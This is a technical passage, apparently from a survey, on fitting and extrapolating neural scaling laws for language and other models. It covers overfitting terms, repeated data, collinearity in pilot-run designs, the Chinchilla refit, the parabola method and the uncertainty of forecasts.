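- **CIFAR-100:** image networks that sorted photographs into 100 classes, with up to 50,000 training images.
- **Darcy:** networks that predicted the pressure of a fluid flowing through a porous material, with up to 9,000 simulated examples.
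- **TinyStories:** transformers with 344,000 to 29 million parameters, which trained on 10,000 to 500 million tokens of simple stories.

They also refitted their formula to five published language-model grids. Two are the Chinchilla and Farseer runs. The third, by Muennighoff and colleagues, is the only one with repeated data. The fourth, by Gadre and colleagues, includes models trained on up to about 640 tokens per parameter. The fifth, by Porian and colleagues, uses a learning-rate schedule like that of Kaplan and colleagues.

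For each set of runs, one test held out roughly the tenth that used the most compute, and another held out the runs with the most unique data. The table gives the log RMSE.

| Runs | Most expensive: additive | Most expensive: Bryant–Liu | Most data: additive | Most data: Bryant–Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.331 | 0.127 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.179 | 0.078 |
| Darcy | 0.322 | 0.169 | 0.385 | 0.171 |
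| TinyStories | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| Chinchilla | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| Muennighoff | 0.093 | 0.060 | 0.109 | 0.046 |
| Gadre | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Porian | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.114 | 0.033 |
| Farseer | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

The formula had the lowest error of all those compared in 16 of the 18 tests. The additive form did slightly better on the largest MNIST datasets. On the TinyStories runs that used the most compute, the additive form, the Farseer formula (0.127) and an older formula for repeated data (0.079) all had lower errors. In both cases, a version without the ceiling L₀ also had a lower error (0.097 on MNIST and 0.123 on TinyStories) than the full formula, so the ceiling seems to contribute to the error.

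Some of the wins are narrow. The additive form was not designed for thousands of passes over the data, so the formula for repeated data is the fairer comparison in the multi-pass studies. In that comparison, the errors on the runs that used the most compute were 0.083 versus 0.091 on CIFAR-100 and 0.169 versus 0.195 on Darcy. The Gadre test has only four held-out runs. Bryant and Liu report p-values below 0.001 for all 16 wins, but they computed them by refitting to 200 resamples of the same pilot runs and testing on the same held-out runs each time, so the p-values don't show whether the wins would hold on new runs.

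The gains on the single-pass language grids are large, but they are poor evidence of overfitting. Without the overfitting term, the error on the Farseer runs that used the most compute rises from 0.005 to 0.020, about the same as the additive form's, so this term accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On the Chinchilla runs, though, the term's fitted γ is only 0.013, so it hardly depends on model size. There it adds curvature by acting as an additional power law in D, with an exponent of 0.18 compared with 1.30 for the other term. On the Farseer grid, it probably adds the interaction between model size and data that the additive form lacks.

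In the Farseer fit, γ is 0.195 and δ is 0.164, so if a laboratory scaled N and D in proportion, the overfitting term would slowly grow and the predicted loss would eventually rise. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the data don't establish that the loss would rise, but the prediction is a reason not to extrapolate the fit very far.

The fitted γ was exactly zero on Darcy, so the formula predicts no rise in loss with model size. On MNIST and CIFAR-100 it was about 0.11, which means that ten times more parameters raise the overfitting term by less than 30%. The U-shaped curve is steep only for the repeated-text runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, where γ = 0.79.

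### Formulas for repeated data

The older formula for repeated data is the one Muennighoff and colleagues proposed. They assumed that each time a model rereads a token, it learns a fixed fraction of what it learned from that token the time before. Summing the series and simplifying gives an effective amount of data,

D′ = D + D·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R = T/D − 1 is the number of passes after the first and R* is a fitted constant, about 15.4. D′ then replaces D in the additive form. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.6, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4. Muennighoff and colleagues treated model size in the same way. Parameters beyond the compute-optimal size for D count for less and less, and the effective size levels off at about 6.3 times the compute-optimal one.

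The formula works well when a model reads the data only a few times. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. But because D′ is never smaller than D, the formula can represent diminishing returns from repetition but can't give a repeated run a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare in this way did have a higher loss than the single pass.

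Muennighoff and colleagues knew about the problem. They fitted their formula to 182 runs, after removing most of those in which extra passes or parameters did harm. They also tried a version in which the exponents α and β shrink as the number of extra passes or parameters grows, so that the loss eventually rises, and fitted it to 296 runs including the harmful ones. That version got the declining value of repeated text wrong, so they kept the one in which the loss never rises. They argued that a laboratory can always stop training early or use a smaller model. This is reasonable if the laboratory knows where the harm begins, but a formula that levels off can't be used to find that point.

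*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* found another problem with the fit. Muennighoff and colleagues took their basic constants from Chinchilla's runs on the same kind of text instead of fitting them to their own runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variance in their single-pass losses, against 99% after a refit. With the refitted constants, the saturation constant for model size rose from 5.3 to 3,294, and the levelling-off almost disappeared. Much of the apparent saturation in parameters had therefore come from the poor baseline fit.

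The same paper proposes keeping the additive form and adding a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β + P·R·N/D

In this formula, repeated tokens still reduce the data term, but each extra pass also adds a penalty, which is greater when the model is large relative to its data. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives N^(1+α) = αA·D/(P·R), so the predicted loss is U-shaped in model size too. It is also U-shaped in the number of passes. The formula fits better still with two or four constants in the penalty instead of one. On a second set of training text, the effective-data formulas had an R² of about 0.63 on multi-pass runs, while every version of the penalty formula had 0.95 to 0.99.

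Chai and Xiong measured the penalty directly by comparing each run on repeated data with a run of the same length on fresh text. The excess loss was proportional to (R·N/D)^1.07, which is very nearly the one-constant penalty, though N now includes the embedding table. Adding a term of this kind to the additive form reduced the typical error over 175 runs to 3%, compared with 13% for effective data.

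The penalty vanishes when R = 0, so it can't explain why the largest single-pass models of Muennighoff and colleagues did worse. The Bryant–Liu formula can, because its overfitting term doesn't depend on the number of passes, but for the same reason it can't predict a loss that rises with more passes.

### One-variable curves that bound or bend the loss

Two earlier formulas describe the loss as a function of a single quantity x, which can be model size, data or compute. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues published one in 2022, and *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* refers to it as M4:

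(L − E)/(L₀ − L)^k = b·x^(−c)

With k = 1, solving for L gives L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = b·x^(−c). This is the Bryant–Liu formula with a single power law in place of its three terms.

M4 keeps the loss between E and L₀, but it can't produce a U-shaped curve, where the same loss occurs at two different sizes. Its left side contains only L, so each loss corresponds to exactly one value of x.

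A smoothly broken power law can turn. With one break, the formula from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* is

L = E + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

When x is well below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the reducible loss falls with a log-log slope of −c₀. When x is well above d, the bracket is approximately (x/d)^(1/f), so the whole factor is approximately (x/d)^(−c₁) and the slope becomes −(c₀ + c₁). The value of d sets where the slope changes, and f sets how gradually it changes.

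c₁ can be negative, and the curve turns upward whenever c₁ < −c₀. For example, if c₀ = 0.3 and c₁ = −0.5, the slope goes from −0.3 to +0.2, so the loss falls and then rises. Each further break adds another factor with its own three constants, and can bend the curve down again.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports that this formula extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the best competing formula did so on 14% and 10%. Some of those tasks measure downstream performance, which can worsen with scale for reasons unrelated to overfitting. In most of the tests, the break lay within the range of the fitted points, so the results show that the formula can extend a curve past a break that is already in the fitted data.

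In Bryant and Liu's refits, the same formula had an error of 0.067 on the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, against 0.023 for the additive form, mostly because they had to compress N, D and compute into one number, x. A one-variable formula can fit runs along a single path through a grid of model and dataset sizes, but it predicts the same loss for all runs with the same x, and their actual losses differ depending on the split between model size and data.

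### Double descent

In double descent, the loss on unseen data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. As model size increases, the peak tends to occur near the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough capacity to fit its training set exactly. Double descent can also occur during training. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in several models trained on 100 million tokens. Their loss was higher at 200 passes over the data and lower again after more passes.

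| Formula | Constants | Can more N raise the loss at fixed D? | Can more passes raise it? | Double descent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive form | 5 | No | No | No |
| Effective data | 7 | No | No | No |
| Additive form plus penalty | 6 to 9 | Yes, if R > 0 | Yes | No |
| Bryant–Liu | 8 | Yes | No | No |
| M4 | 3 or 4, for one variable | No | No | No |
| Broken power law, one break | 6, for one variable | Yes | Yes | No |
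| Broken power law, two breaks | 9, for one variable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bryant–Liu formula has no second descent because h is a sum of exponentials in ln N and is therefore convex in ln N. Once a convex function starts to rise, it never falls again. The penalty formulas have no second descent for the same reason.

Bryant and Liu saw no double descent in their experiments, and they say the way they measured loss likely explains why. They recorded the best validation loss reached so far, which hides much of the peak. A narrow peak could also have fallen between two of their widely spaced model sizes.

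Recording the best checkpoint gives a running minimum, which can't increase with training time, so the data could never have shown a rise with more passes, and the formula doesn't have to allow for one. This suits a laboratory that can go back to its best checkpoint. It is less suitable if the learning rate decays toward a planned end, because an early checkpoint then comes from a model still training at a high rate. Chai and Xiong warn that intermediate checkpoints can rank settings in the wrong order, and they trained a separate run for each length. The published multi-pass grid also records the final loss, so the constants fitted to it describe a different quantity from those fitted to MNIST.

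### Regularization can remove the rise

The rise in loss also depends on the recipe. Weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, makes memorizing harder. The usual setting is 0.1. When Kim and colleagues tuned it for each model size, the best values were 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these settings the loss fell at every step up in size, and a power law with a floor described it well:

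L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. The floor of 3.43 applies to 200 million tokens under this recipe and is not the irreducible loss of text. Four model sizes are also few for a formula with three constants. But the same data that gave a U-shape under the standard recipe gave a monotone curve under a better one.

Other results agree with this. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%, although it also raised the loss of single-pass runs. Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout, another common regularizer, so other training recipes may allow more repetition of the data than theirs did. Muennighoff and colleagues had guessed that better regularization would make the loss level off instead of rising.

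This weakens the case for treating the U-shape as a law. Bryant and Liu say that their constants hold only for a fixed recipe. If a lab fits the formula to pilot runs with a weight decay of 0.1, the predicted N* is a limit for that recipe only, and a larger model with stronger regularization may still do better.

### Turns beyond the pilot runs

Suppose that a broken power law has c₀ = 0.3, c₁ = −0.5 and f = 0.5, and that the largest pilot is a tenth of the size where the slope changes. Its reducible loss is only 0.25% above a straight power law. At 100 times the pilot's size, the reducible loss is more than three times what the straight power law predicts. Adding constants to the formula would not help, because the pilots contain almost no information about the break.

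A formula with a built-in overfitting term has a similar difficulty. It always predicts a turn if γ is above zero, but the turn's location depends on constants that the pilot runs may barely constrain. In the TinyStories fit, the largest model had 29 million parameters. At about 2.2 million unique tokens, the middle of that grid, the fitted constants put N* at roughly 450 million parameters, about 15 times the size of the largest model. Changing γ alone across its uncertainty range, from 0.007 to 0.053, moves N* from about 13 billion parameters down to 140 million.

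## Runs that cannot pin down the formula

A forecast can miss because the formula has the wrong shape, or because the shape is right but the pilot runs leave its constants uncertain. The formula can fit the pilot runs closely in either case, but the remedies differ. If the shape is wrong, more runs of the same kind only make the wrong forecast more precise. If the constants are uncertain, the laboratory needs different runs or a formula with fewer constants.

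Refitting a formula to different selections of the pilot runs helps show whether its extrapolation error comes from the formula itself or from uncertain constants. When Videau and colleagues fitted the additive form to the low-compute edges of the Farseer grid, its error on runs far from those edges was large but barely changed between refits (a standard deviation of 0.48 percentage points), which suggests that the formula is wrong. The Farseer formula's error on those runs varied widely between refits, which suggests that its constants are uncertain.

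### Runs at a single ratio

Many laboratories train all their pilot models at one ratio of tokens to parameters, such as 20, because they intend to train the final model at that ratio. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that such runs can barely separate the effects of model size and data. The two increase together, which statisticians call collinearity.

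If every run has D = kN, the additive form becomes

L = A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β) + E

Both power terms now depend on N alone, and both fall as N grows. Only the difference between α and β distinguishes them. With the published Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio of the two terms changes by just 18% when the model size grows by a factor of 15. If the exponents are equal, nothing distinguishes the terms, and the formula reduces to

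L = (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α) + E

The runs then determine the sum in brackets but not A or B. Suppose that both exponents are 0.31, the floor is 1.69 and all the pilots have 20 tokens per parameter. One laboratory's fit gives A = B = 400, and another's gives A = 200 and B = 906. The two fits agree on every pilot run, whatever its size. For a model with 1 billion parameters, they predict these losses:

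| Tokens per parameter | A = 400, B = 400 | A = 200, B = 906 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.862 | 3.200 |
| 20 | 2.595 | 2.595 |
| 200 | 2.464 | 2.299 |

The two fits also imply very different compute-optimal ratios, 1 token per parameter for the first and about 130 for the second.

In practice, the two exponents are rarely exactly equal, so the runs contain some information about the split between A and B. But shifting some of the loss from one term to the other changes the predictions along the line D = kN only in proportion to the gap between the exponents. Least-squares fitting squares the errors, so the evidence against a wrong split shrinks with the square of the gap, and halving the gap leaves a quarter of the evidence.

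The condition number compares how precisely the runs determine the best-determined and worst-determined combinations of constants. Kricheli and colleagues prove that for A and B it grows as 1/ε², where ε = |α − β|. For the Chinchilla exponents, ε is 0.06 and 1/ε² is 278. The condition number also depends on the model sizes, and for their 14 sizes it was between 1,000 and 10,000. At 10,000, the worst-determined combination is 100 times as uncertain as the best-determined one. They also calculate that the confidence interval for A in the five-constant formula is roughly 10,000 times as wide as that for the bracketed sum in the reduced formula.

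This does not prevent a laboratory from forecasting larger models at the same ratio, because the forecast needs only the bracketed sum. A separate power law for each ratio predicted the largest runs on the Farseer grid well, which is consistent with this. But the fit is unreliable for choosing a different ratio, or for stating how much of the loss comes from model size and how much from data.

### The evidence from small models

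To test the argument, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. They compared two designs with similar numbers of runs. One covered a narrow range, with 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes from 10 million to 276 million tokens, which gave ratios from well under 1 to about 55. They fitted four formulas to each design, including the additive and Kaplan forms, and tested all the fits on the same held-out runs.

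The varied design had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, and its average R² on the held-out runs was 0.93, against 0.84 for the fan. The fan fit the training runs better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.95, so its disadvantage appeared only in extrapolation.

The 1,500 comparisons are much less independent than they sound, because they consist of 50 combinations of text, formula and number of passes, each fitted with 30 random seeds to the same training runs. The varied design still won on average in 49 of the 50 combinations, a clear result for models of this size. The proof that varied designs do better covers only a single ratio, but the losing design here contained 12. The laws describe training loss, averaged over the last 100 batches of each pass, so for the second and third passes they partly reflect memorization.

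Other comparisons were closer:

- On held-out runs that continued the fan, the varied design won 72% of the time, and on two of the five text collections the designs were about even.
- With the fan at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the varied design won 19 of 30 comparisons, too few to rule out chance.
- On runs that other groups had published, including models above 1 billion parameters, varied selections won only about half the time. Those selections all contained several ratios, so they don't contradict the proof, but they show no advantage at the sizes that matter most to a laboratory.

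Collinearity doesn't explain every case where the varied runs did better than the fan. Of the formulas Kricheli and colleagues compared, the Kaplan form had the largest gap between designs, with an R² of 0.51 for the fan and 0.91 for the varied runs on one text collection. Yet its constants were the best determined, because its two terms have more distinct exponents. The researchers attribute this failure to bias, meaning that the formula has the wrong shape and fitting it to the fan's runs produced a compromise that suited only those runs.

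They also devised a test that needs only the planned ratios and a rough value of β. Let V be the variance of k^(−β) across the ratios, and m the average of k^(−2β). The condition number for A and B should stay below about 100 if

V ≥ (1 + m)²/100

Of 24 published designs, 13 missed the target. Three of those used a single ratio, and most of the others missed by less than a factor of four. Kricheli and colleagues say a miss of that size leaves the split between size and data weakly determined but does not make the fit unusable. The Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed by a factor of more than five, but their constants were unreliable for a different reason.

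### The Chinchilla refit

Hoffmann and colleagues never published the losses behind their formula, so Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the runs from a chart. Each point's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They fitted the additive form to these runs with the same method and got quite different constants. The table also gives their fit with five outlying runs included. Standard errors are in brackets.

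| Constant | Original fit | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.512 (0.03) |

Rounding caused part of the mismatch between the published formula and the data. The optimizer, the program that searches for the best constants, caused the rest. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of their lead authors later confirmed.

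The same fault produced confidence intervals that were far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that β/(α + β), the exponent that sets how fast the compute-optimal model grows with compute, lay between 0.454 and 0.455. They estimated this range by refitting the formula to resampled sets of runs, but the optimizer stopped early each time, so the constants barely moved from their starting values. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so by their calculation an interval as narrow as the original would take about 600,000 runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

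The refit also resolved a contradiction in the original paper. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted constants imply about 20.

The last two columns show that the data only loosely determine some constants, even when the optimizer works. Adding five runs, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, multiplied B by six. But β and E also changed, and the changes nearly cancel, so at 100 billion tokens E + B/D^β is 2.015 in one fit and 2.024 in the other. The exponent β/(α + β) hardly changed. The loss predicted inside the range is therefore quite stable, but the fitted B is too sensitive to the choice of runs to be treated as a property of language models.

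### Equally good fits, different forecasts

The cancellation stops outside the range. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the forecasts can then differ. They fitted the additive form to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the pilots for Meta's Llama 3. They used the usual method, which starts an optimizer from a few thousand combinations of constants (here 3,125) and keeps the best result. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well.

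At 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts from these equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, depending on the set of runs. The forecasts differed much less in loss, because near the floor a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute. But compute is the relevant figure for a laboratory with a target loss and a budget.

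Some of this spread comes from poor optimization. The usual method doesn't show how close its fit is to the best possible one, and for these four sets its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. A better optimizer would rule out some of the rival fits, but not all of them. On a simulated set of runs, two fits both within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, propose a way to make the search reliable. For any fixed α and β, the additive form is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary regression finds them exactly, and the optimizer has to search over only two exponents instead of five constants. In their example, this reduced the condition number of the search from 3.5 × 10¹¹ to about 11. This method doesn't add information to the data, however, so if all the runs share one ratio, the regression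 for A and B still has the same collinearity.

### Parabolas at fixed compute

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split of compute without fitting the whole loss surface. For each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. They plotted loss against the logarithm of model size, fitted a parabola, and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. They then fitted a straight line through the logarithms of the best sizes and budgets to extrapolate to larger budgets. Many laboratories have copied this method.

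Czech and colleagues show that this gives the wrong answer even when the data have no noise and the additive form is exactly right. The reason is that the true curve is lopsided. Let w = ln(N/N*), where N* is the true best size. At fixed compute, a larger N means proportionally fewer tokens, and the additive form becomes

L = E + G·(e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β)

where G doesn't depend on w. Expanding the exponentials gives

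L = constant + G·[(α + β)·w²/2 + (β² − α²)·w³/6 + …]

The squared term gives the parabola. The cubed term is zero only if α = β. Otherwise it makes the curve steeper on one side of the optimum and moves the lowest point of the fitted parabola toward the other side. With 15 sizes evenly spaced in ln N, reaching a distance h on either side of the optimum, the shift in ln N is about (α − β)·h²/9.

With the published Chinchilla exponents and model sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the optimum, this overestimates the best model size by about 5% and underestimates the number of tokens by about 5%, the same error as in Czech and colleagues' simulations. With sizes from half to twice the optimum, the error is 0.3%. With exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, an imbalance closer to that of some models that combine text with images or sound, the wider range of sizes gives an error of 23%.

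Using a narrow range of sizes may reduce this problem, but it makes a second one worse. Nobody knows the optimum in advance, so the sizes are often off centre, and a parabola fitted to a narrow range on one side of the minimum locates the minimum badly. If the sizes are equally off centre at every budget, all the estimates shift by the same factor and the slope of the final line is still correct. If the misplacement grows with the budget, the slope is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. In simulations that combined lopsided curves with off-centre sizes, the error in the best number of tokens reached 35%.

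On the Llama 3 pilots, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the additive form. Czech and colleagues estimate that using the parabola method at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model would waste 6.5% of the compute. Lopsided curves explain little of the discrepancy, since the two fitted exponents were nearly equal. Most of it disappeared when they removed off-centre runs and budgets whose curves were too flat to show a clear minimum. The estimate of wasted compute depends on the additive form being correct at that scale. If model size and data interact, neither method gives the true optimum.

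### How an error in one run grows

An error in a single pilot run also has more effect on a forecast the further the forecast reaches. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, work this out for the simplest case, a straight line through the logarithms of loss and scale. The prediction at a target scale is a weighted sum of the measured log losses. With K runs at log scales u₁ to u_K, averaging ū, the weight of run j for a target u* is

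h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where S is the sum of the squared distances (u_k − ū)² over all the runs. If the measured log loss of run j is off by ε, the forecast is off by h_j·ε.

The first part, 1/K, is the run's share in setting the height of the line. The second part is its share in setting the slope, which the distance to the target then multiplies. For four runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, the weights are:

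| Target, relative to the largest pilot | Smallest pilot | Second | Third | Largest pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the compute | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 times | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 times | −1.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

At 1,000 times the compute, a loss 1% too high in the largest pilot raises the forecast by 1.6%, and the same error in the smallest pilot lowers it by 1.1%. If all four runs have independent errors of about 1%, the forecast's typical error is 2.1% at 1,000 times the compute and 2.9% at 100,000 times. The smallest and largest runs affect the forecast most, so a laboratory that can repeat some pilots should repeat those two.

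These figures are optimistic because they assume a straight line, which has no floor. When the floor is unknown, the middle runs matter too, because they determine the curvature. For example, the earlier curve has a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15. If it is measured at 1, 10 and 100 times the starting compute and a straight line is fitted to the three runs, an error of 0.6% (0.02 nats) in the middle one shifts any forecast by only 0.2%. If a floor is fitted as well, the same error shifts the forecast by about 4% at 10⁴ times the starting compute and by 7% to 10% at 10⁶ times.

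Lourie and colleagues observed this with real models when they fitted the additive form to several independent sets of 128 runs, each covering four model sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of the floor varied widely. The floor also affected their comparison of two transformer designs, which differ in where they rescale the signals between layers. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the one that did worse in the measured range appeared to overtake the other at larger scales, but it never did so when they fitted a shared floor.

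### Choosing better runs

Kricheli and colleagues use their test to recommend training at two well-separated ratios, dividing the runs equally between them, and spacing the model sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale. With β = 0.28, the ratios 20 and 400 pass the test but 20 and 100 fail. The test is only a rough screen, though. With ten of their own model sizes, the exact condition number for the ratios 20 and 100 was 80, which meets the target, so they advise calculating the exact value before training anything. They have not yet trained a set of runs this way.

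Two extreme ratios are the best choice only if the formula is right. They give the most information about A and B, but they can't show whether the loss between them follows the formula. Using a few of the runs at intermediate ratios provides that check, but makes the estimates of A and B somewhat less precise.

Grids made only of low-compute edges have a similar gap. Their very lopsided runs avoid collinearity, but they leave out the corner where model size and data are both large, which is where an interaction between the two shows most clearly. If a formula fitted to the edges mispredicts a run in that corner by much more than the noise between runs, the laboratory should change the formula before extrapolating. Such a run can take nearly as much compute as all the edge runs together. On the Farseer grid, the largest single run used 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the edge runs used 5.1 × 10²¹ in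 total. A run partway toward the corner takes less compute but gives a weaker test.

If a laboratory already has runs at only one ratio, it should fit the reduced formula, which has a single coefficient in place of A and B. The reduced formula gives the same forecasts along that ratio and none for other ratios. In general, a laboratory should fit only as many constants as its runs can determine. Adding more power-law terms made forecasts worse on the Pythia models because the runs could not determine the extra constants.

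### Stating the uncertainty

A single forecast doesn't show this uncertainty, so several groups have proposed publishing a range. The simplest method is the bootstrap, which Besiroglu and colleagues used. They drew 240 runs at random from their 240, with repeats allowed, refitted the formula, and did this 4,000 times. The spread of the refitted constants estimates their uncertainty, provided that the optimizer converges each time.

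Mlodozeniec and Frei compute the full range of forecasts from every fit that is nearly as good as the best. Their algorithm divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest fitting error that any point in each box could have. It discards a box if even that error is too high and subdivides the others. The remaining boxes contain every near-optimal fit, so the highest and lowest forecasts among them form an envelope guaranteed to include the forecasts of all those fits. The guarantee covers only the additive form and the range of constants searched. The envelope's width depends on how much worse than the best a fit is allowed to be, so it doesn't give the probability of any outcome.

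A Bayesian method can give probabilities for how a scaling curve will continue. It starts from a prior, a description of which curves are plausible before seeing any data, and updates it with the measured runs. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built their prior from simulated curves that fall smoothly, fall with one to three changes of slope, or fall, rise and fall again as in double descent. They trained a small transformer on 1.6 million of these curves to take the first part of each curve and give a probability distribution for the rest. The trained network can then extrapolate a real scaling curve in one quick calculation, without any fitting.

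On 192 curves from published language models, the method had a log RMSE of 0.027, against 0.041 for the best conventional formula. On curves with double descent, its error was 0.034, against 0.047 for the formula. It did worse than a formula on simple curves such as those for machine translation, where its error was 0.025, compared with 0.014 for a Bayesian fit of the one-variable formula M4. This is probably because the network also had to allow for complications that these curves didn't have.

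Lee and colleagues also checked whether their intervals were calibrated, meaning that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. On the language-model curves, the mean squared gap between the stated and actual frequencies was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the best of the other Bayesian fits. Taken at face value, 0.06 still implies a typical gap of about 25 percentage points, so the intervals are better than the alternatives but not yet reliable.

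The network's uncertainty can also help choose the next run. Starting from four measured points on a curve, Lee and colleagues repeatedly added the point where the network was least certain, and its predictions improved steadily. But the method handles only one variable at a time, so it can't be used to choose a ratio of tokens to parameters.

Its intervals also depend on the assumptions in the prior. Lee and colleagues judged that a break after a falling segment is too hard to predict when the data show no sign of it, so they trained the network to assume that the current trend continues. In one of their double-descent examples, the measured points covered only the first descent, and the network missed the rise that followed.

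## Untuned small runs and the Kaplan–Chinchilla dispute

Fitting a scaling law assumes that each pilot run reaches the best loss possible for its model size and amount of data. This is reasonable only if the pilots are about equally well trained. If every pilot's loss is 3% too high, the curve moves up and keeps its slope, but if only the small pilots are poorly trained, the slope changes and the forecast is wrong even when the formula is right.

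Whether a badly tuned small run raises or lowers the forecast depends on the formula. If the earlier curve, with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15, is measured at 1, 10 and 100 times the starting compute, and poor tuning makes the smallest run's loss 0.1 nats too high, a straight line on log-log axes becomes steeper. Its forecast at 10⁴ times the starting compute falls from 1.96 to 1.90. With a power law that includes a floor, the curve seems to flatten sooner, so the fitted floor rises from 1.70 to 2.07 and the forecast rises from 2.20 to 2.30. If the largest run is the badly tuned one, both forecasts rise, and the one with a floor reaches 2.54.

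Tuning means choosing hyperparameters such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the model) and the batch size (the amount of text the model reads between updates). Poorly tuned small runs are a major reason the two best-known scaling studies gave opposite advice.

### Two answers to one question

Both studies were about how to split a compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the data. With ten times the compute, a laboratory would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the model-size exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should each grow about threefold with ten times the compute.

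By 2022 several developers had put most of their extra compute into model size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the compute used for Gopher would have produced a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat all three models on a wide range of tasks. This shows that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but one comparison at one budget can't determine the exponent relating optimal model size to compute. That estimate still comes from the small runs.

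Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculated in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling rules are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge at larger scales, so Kaplan's pilot runs gave little sign of the difference. They attribute a 3.7-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to Chinchilla's rule, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's rule before and that Chinchilla's is correct.

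Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in their caveats that they might have failed to tune an important hyperparameter, and that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs.

### The learning-rate schedule

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate gradually over about 131 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. To estimate the loss for a smaller token budget, they read it off partway through a run, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this method underestimated how well short runs perform.

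The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of this explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to early training curves that had not converged. But both teams concluded that compute-optimal training stops well short of convergence, so stopping before convergence was not the mistake.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the effect of Kaplan's learning-rate schedule. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters in over 900 runs. The best runs used at most 10 billion tokens, and by then Kaplan's schedule would have lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Matching each run's schedule to its budget lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

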